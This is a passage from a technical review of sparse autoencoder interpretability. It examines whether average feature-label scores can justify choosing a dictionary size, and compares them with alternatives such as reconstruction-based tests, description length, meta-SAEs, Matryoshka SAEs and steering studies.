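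Cunningham and colleagues used random directions as a control for simulation. Their learned features scored far higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M. This advantage shrank in later layers, and the improvement over the other methods was minimal in the last one. They suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that the features of late layers are best described by their effect on the output, which the explainer is not given. A comparison of dictionary sizes in such a layer could provide little evidence about learned structure without the same control.

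The researchers also repeated the comparison using only random fragments. All scores dropped considerably, though the learned features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers. They expect this version to score sparse features too low, because those features fire less often in a small random sample. The same reasoning applies to large dictionaries, so dropping the strongest examples from a small test would replace one bias with another.

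In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They reported that sparse autoencoders can interpret a transformer, the standard design for language models, that has had no training.

Single-token features are one way average label scores could rise with dictionary size without any learned structure in the model. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires only on the word "bank". The label "the word 'bank'" then predicts the feature well, although the network has learned nothing about banks. A larger dictionary has room for more of these features. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a dictionary of 4,000 features must combine many of them, while one of 65,000 could give almost every token its own. The average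 score might well be higher for the larger dictionary as a result.

The label is correct in that the feature does respond to that word, but the score measures only whether a description predicts a feature's activity, not whether training put anything worth describing into the network. Random directions score near chance, so an arbitrary dictionary does not score well. The SAE trained on an untrained network is a harder control because it has adapted to the statistics of its input.

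Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* both point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly while revealing no structure. Like an entry in a lookup table, each feature would respond to a tiny range of nearly identical inputs. A label that repeated the phrase in those inputs would probably score well if a test could find enough examples. Van der Ben and colleagues cite a related result in which SAEs with good reconstruction and sparsity detected only a small subset of the true features.

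Gao and colleagues come closest to a test that can tell a better dictionary from a finer lookup table. They use their token patterns to predict every feature's activation, rebuild the activation vector from the predictions, and put it back into GPT-2 small. The loss in the model's next-token predictions then measures how much the labels leave out. Before rebuilding the vector, they multiply each feature's predicted values $s$ by a constant $c$ to bring them as close as possible to the true values $a$. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error $E[(a-cs)^2]$ to zero gives

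$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

If a pattern fires in many wrong places, $E[s^2]$ is large compared with $E[sa]$, and the predictions shrink towards zero. The test therefore penalizes an over-broad label even when it never misses a real firing. The penalty for missing firings is larger for a common feature than for a rare one, and a feature without a label contributes nothing, so the test needs no separate rule for weighting features or handling missing scores.

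Larger and sparser dictionaries also did better on this test. They explained more of the model than a control based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, the kind of structure a lookup table would capture first. These results are stronger evidence for large dictionaries than a higher average label score, but they come from one small model and from labels that can express only simple patterns.

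## Whether a label score can justify a dictionary size

A researcher who chooses a dictionary size because its features have the highest average label score relies on four premises:

1. The score measures how well a label fits its feature.
2. The fit of the label measures how interpretable the feature is.
3. The average over features measures the quality of the dictionary.
4. The size with the highest average is the right size.

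The evidence on scoring weakens the premises about fit and interpretability but does not refute them. Small tests let over-broad labels pass, and a low score may come from a weak explainer or scorer, but the scores carry information about individual features. Even if every feature's score were accurate, the researcher would still have to show that these scores support a conclusion about the whole dictionary, and that this conclusion justifies a particular size.

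### What an average leaves out

An average label score covers only the features in a dictionary, so a concept that no feature represents cannot lower the average. A researcher could raise the average by deleting the lowest-scoring half of the features, although the remaining dictionary would represent less of the model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured what small dictionaries lack by adding features from larger SAEs to smaller ones, all trained on GPT-2 small. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the small dictionary was missing. If the error rises, the small dictionary already represented that information and now counts it twice, so they replace its similar features with the added one. They call this method stitching, and they use the similarity of decoder directions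 to predict which features carry new information.

Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768 features. One of them fires on "make sure". On inputs that activate it, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary. The smaller dictionary's label scores don't reflect this gap, because it has no "make sure" feature to score.

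An average also gives more weight to a concept that is split across more features. Suppose a dictionary has one punctuation feature that scores 0.9 and nine features on other topics that score 0.6, for an average of 0.63. A larger dictionary replaces the punctuation feature with ten features for commas, full stops, question marks and so on, each scoring 0.9. The average rises to 0.76 because punctuation, an easy topic, now counts ten times. No label has improved, and the dictionary no longer has a feature for punctuation in general.

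An average label score can also miss gaps within a feature, such as those caused by absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAE designs with the same number of features and the same L0 of 40. Their label scores were comparable, but their absorption rates were 0.49 and 0.05.

### A dictionary with no structure

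The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues use as a limiting case is a problem for the premise that the highest average score marks the right size. Its directions fill the whole space, so one always points exactly the same way as the activation vector, and that feature's activation value supplies the length. A single active feature therefore reconstructs any vector perfectly without revealing any structure.

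Nobody could build this dictionary for arbitrary vectors. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and it would take more than $10^{380}$ directions to ensure that one of them always accounts for at least 90% of a vector's squared length. But real activations are much less spread out, and a dictionary could memorise the vectors in one data set. Reconstruction, sparsity and label fit can all keep improving as the dictionary grows towards this useless limit, so none of them has to peak at a size where the features are most informative.

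Adding reconstruction error to the comparison does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across dictionary sizes, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and can more easily reach a low error.

### Too few and too many features

Zhang and Wang start from an ideal in which features and concepts match one to one. Let $m$ be the number of features and $n_{\text{ideal}}$ the number of concepts in the layer. This match is impossible whenever the two numbers differ. The first two columns of the table follow their account, and the last column adds how each fault would affect an average of accurate label scores.

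| Number of features | Possible fault | Effect on the average label score |
|---|---|---|
| $m < n_{\text{ideal}}$ | Some concepts have no feature | None |
| $m < n_{\text{ideal}}$ | One feature mixes several concepts | Lowers it |
| $m > n_{\text{ideal}}$ | Some features are dead | None if the test skips them |
| $m > n_{\text{ideal}}$ | Several features represent one concept | None if each label fits |

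In principle, the average label score falls only when features combine unrelated concepts. A high average is therefore some evidence that a dictionary's features don't do this, but no evidence that the dictionary is small enough. Measured scores can still fall as dictionaries grow, but this may be because explainers and scorers handle fine distinctions badly.

The account also needs a stated level of detail, because $n_{\text{ideal}}$ has no value until someone decides what counts as one concept. If base64 is one concept, the three base64 features in the dictionary of 4,096 are redundant. If each of the three represents a separate concept, the single feature in the dictionary of 512 mixes them. Which dictionary ranks higher therefore depends on that decision. Zhang and Wang define a feature with a single meaning relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and acknowledge that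 nobody can observe the full set for a real language model. They can check the condition directly only on artificial data, where the concepts are known.

There is also no single size at which a dictionary goes from having too few features to having too many. In the stitching experiments, the dictionary of 1,536 features already contained finer versions of features in the dictionary of 768, but it still lacked information that was present in the dictionary of 3,072. By the standard of one feature per concept, the dictionary of 1,536 could be too large for some topics and too small for others.

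### What label scores are good for

Label scores are most useful for rejecting dictionaries. If people will read the features, a dictionary whose features are hard to label is little use to them, however well it reconstructs the activations. A bias of a few hundredths in the scores cannot hide the large gap between trained features and random directions, but it could easily reverse a choice between two dictionary sizes whose scores differ by 0.03.

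Label scores are also cheap to compute. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, running detection on 1,000 features with 100 passages each costs about $6. A researcher could therefore screen a dozen dictionaries for less than $100, not counting the cost of writing the labels.

Another advantage of label scores is that they do not require a list of concepts in advance. Gao and colleagues also tested their dictionaries on 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, by finding the single feature that best predicts each answer. Unlike a label score, this test can reveal a missing concept, but they warn that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary with unexpected but sensible features would do badly on these tasks and could still get good label scores.

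It is reasonable to set a minimum label score and drop the dictionaries that fall below it, but choosing among the rest requires a measure that covers the whole dictionary.

### Rebuilding activations from labels

One such measure is the test described earlier, in which Gao and colleagues rebuild the activations from the labels' predictions and check how much the language model's loss rises. Its scaling step has a simple meaning for a feature that is either on or off. With $F$ the tokens on which the feature fires and $L$ the tokens that fit the label, the true value $a$ and the predicted value $s$ are both 0 or 1, and

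$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]} = \frac{|F\cap L|}{|L|} = \text{precision}$$

The share of the feature's mean squared activation that the scaled prediction accounts for is

$$1-\frac{E[(a-cs)^2]}{E[a^2]} = \frac{E[sa]^2}{E[a^2]\,E[s^2]} = \text{precision}\times\text{recall}$$

A label that is four times too broad or four times too narrow accounts for a quarter of its feature.

The results for single features do not simply add up, though, and this is where the measure differs most from an average. Take the earlier case of three equally common base64 features that all keep the label "base64 strings" and score about 0.58 each. Write the three decoder directions as $u+v_1$, $u+v_2$ and $u+v_3$, where $u$ is their mean and the $v_j$ add up to zero. Each label has a precision of one third, so on every base64 token the labels together predict

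$$\tfrac{1}{3}(u+v_1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(u+v_2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(u+v_3) = u$$

If the active feature is the first one, the error is $v_1$. When the three directions are nearly the same, the error is close to zero, and the vague labels add almost nothing to the model's loss. When the directions differ in ways that matter to the model, its loss rises. The test therefore penalizes a missed distinction according to how much it changes the model's predictions, whereas an average label score applies the same penalty of 0.42 per feature in both cases.

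The change in loss needs a sensible scale. Gao and colleagues put reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, without using any labels. Measured against a baseline that sets the activations to zero, the reconstructions preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But the resulting loss was equivalent to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Almost any dictionary would score well on the first measure, because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly. The compute comparison also shows that much can be lost in reconstruction, before any feature is labelled.

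The full test with English labels would be expensive because it needs a prediction for every feature on every token. At EleutherAI's July 2024 estimate for GPT-4o mini, simulating 131,000 features on 1,000 passages would cost about $123,000. A cheaper version could replace a random sample of features and leave the others at their true values, but it would miss errors that add up or cancel across features.

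The test still does not rule out the limiting case. If labels can be as long and numerous as one likes, a lookup table whose labels quote exact texts would reconstruct every activation. The test therefore also needs some penalty for the size of the explanation.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose such a charge. They treat an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to specify which features are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$ and $B$ bits for each activation value, the number of bits is at most about

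$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the 768 original activations at the same precision.

Under this formula, doubling the dictionary size adds one bit for every active feature, or 65 bits in this example. The larger dictionary shortens the message only if it lowers L0 to about 62 without increasing the error. In general, doubling shortens the message if L0 falls by a fraction greater than $1/(B+\log_2 D+1)$.

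The opposite extreme is a lookup table with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. *Interpretability as Compression* gives its length as 13,993 bits, but a commenter on the forum version could not reproduce the number. One of the researchers replied that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the entry by the 7 bits for its value. The formula adds these terms, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has a shorter description than the table, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10, and the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance while the table recovers all of it.

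The lookup table does worse when the description length includes the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out because the sender transmits it only once, which adds very few bits per token for an ordinary SAE and a large data set. But a lookup table needs a new entry of 768 numbers for nearly every activation vector, which adds about 5,376 bits each time. The total description is then longer than the original activations, so including the decoder rules out the structureless dictionary.

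Description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with the same error. For the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the formula with 7-bit values gives 584 bits at 768 features and 1,035 bits at 98,304, but the small dictionary's error is 2.4 times as large. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore first set a maximum error. They train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that stay within this limit, round the activations as coarsely as it allows, and choose the SAE with the shortest description. They calculate this length using the entropy of each feature's activations, the average number of bits an efficient code would need, instead of the upper bound.

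They tried the procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries with more active features contained small fragments or dense patterns, while wider, sparser ones contained features close to whole digits from the data. Strokes seem the most sensible parts, but that is the researchers' visual judgement about small images, and it does not show that the method would pick a useful width for a language model.

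The method can also tell useful splitting from wasteful splitting. Take two concepts, "red" and "triangle", each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each, or it can have three features that never fire together: red only, triangle only, and red triangle. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the two options by adding up the entropies of the features. Here are two cases worked out with their formulas:

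| Inputs with both concepts | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

A dictionary with features for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" is sparser than one with only "red" and "triangle", whether or not the two concepts usually occur together. Its description length is shorter only when they usually do. Label scores can't justify choosing either dictionary, because all three labels can be perfect.

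Someone still has to choose the level of detail, now by setting the error limit. Another reader of the forum post asked whether one SAE might be best when the receiver can tolerate a large error and a different one when the error must be small. The researchers expected this to happen at a fixed precision but had not tested it rigorously. If they are right, description length can be used to pick a dictionary size only after someone decides how much error is acceptable, which depends on the task.

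### Features that break down further

A fixed task might be unnecessary if some dictionary size gave what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. Stitching suggests that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the features of large dictionaries are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" expressed each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a set of 2,304.

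The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The 2,304 parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features trained on the same model. Many features of a large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of features that a smaller dictionary represents separately. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. The label "Albert Einstein" could still get a near-perfect score, so label scores cannot detect that a feature is a combination.

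To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so the test did not check whether the parts distinguish Einstein from another German physicist, for example. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% might include information specific to Einstein that is missing from the parts. Even a complete decomposition would not establish that the language model computes with the parts instead of the whole.

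There is stronger evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary will converge on a final set of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one based on the task. They acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right size for a given task, that they studied only two language models, and that their dictionaries were much smaller than the largest in use.

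### Several sizes in one dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, avoid choosing a single size. Bussmann and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and train the SAE to reconstruct the activations several times over, using only the first $m$ features each time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in M}\Big\| x-\Big(b+\sum_{i\le m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big)\Big\|^2$$

A further term, omitted here, prevents dead features. For the main dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, $M$ contained the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

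The sum discourages absorption. Suppose a feature for "words beginning with S" is among the first 2,048 and a feature for "short" comes much later. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the word "short" without the later ones, so the error rises if the broad feature does not fire on it. At an L0 of 40, this design needed only one feature per letter to represent the first letter of a word, while BatchTopK, the comparison design, used three.

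The nested dictionary has moderate drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

The researchers also used the nested parts of one SAE as separate dictionaries. Its parts had 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 features, with average L0 values of 22, 25, 27, 29 and 32. Subtracting each value from the next shows how unevenly the activity is distributed:

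| Position in the order | Features | Active on an average token | Mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,304 | 2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 2,304 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609 to 9,216 | 4,608 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217 to 18,432 | 9,216 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 18,432 | 3 | 0.02% |

A plain average of label scores over this dictionary would give half its weight to the last group, which supplies only 3 of the 32 active features on a typical token, and 6% to the first group, which supplies 22. Separate scores for each group would be more informative and would let readers compare broad and narrow features within a single training run. A test with random negatives would still favour the later groups, whose features fire up to about sixty times less often than the first group's.

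Nesting replaces the choice of one size with a choice of several. In a trial with three nested sizes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved more of the language model's performance, but absorption was worse. With ten sizes, absorption improved slightly, while the model's performance and the label scores dropped significantly. Label scores were a useful check here, because absorption alone would have favoured ten sizes.

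The order of the features does not make them canonical either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same valuable features will recur in another training run or at another sparsity level. A researcher who labels the first 2,048 features of one run may have to label a new set for the next.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

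Even if the task should decide the dictionary size, a label score could be a useful shortcut, provided it predicts how well a dictionary performs the task. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this for steering, in which a researcher adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The study trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six target L0 values from 50 to 820, and compared each SAE's average label score on *SAEBench* with a steering score. The steering score was the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which a language model gave the output for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

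The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Kendall's coefficient is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, 0.298 means that choosing the SAE with the better label score would also pick the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

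Part of this link may come from the labels. If the judge checks the output for the concept in the feature's label, a wrong label lowers both scores, even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect on the model.

The correlation also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and −0.22 at 520, although with only 15 SAEs at each level, the last three values could all be due to chance. It varied by language model too, from 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 3B.

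The researchers then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to around zero. The average label score of the whole dictionary therefore seems to be of little help to someone who will steer with a few carefully chosen features.

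All 90 dictionaries had about 16,000 features, so the study did not test whether the dictionary size with the best labels is also the best for steering. Testing that would require the same comparison at several dictionary sizes, with L0 held fixed. The study covered both rare and common features, because L0 varied and the average firing rate ranged from about 0.3% to 5%.
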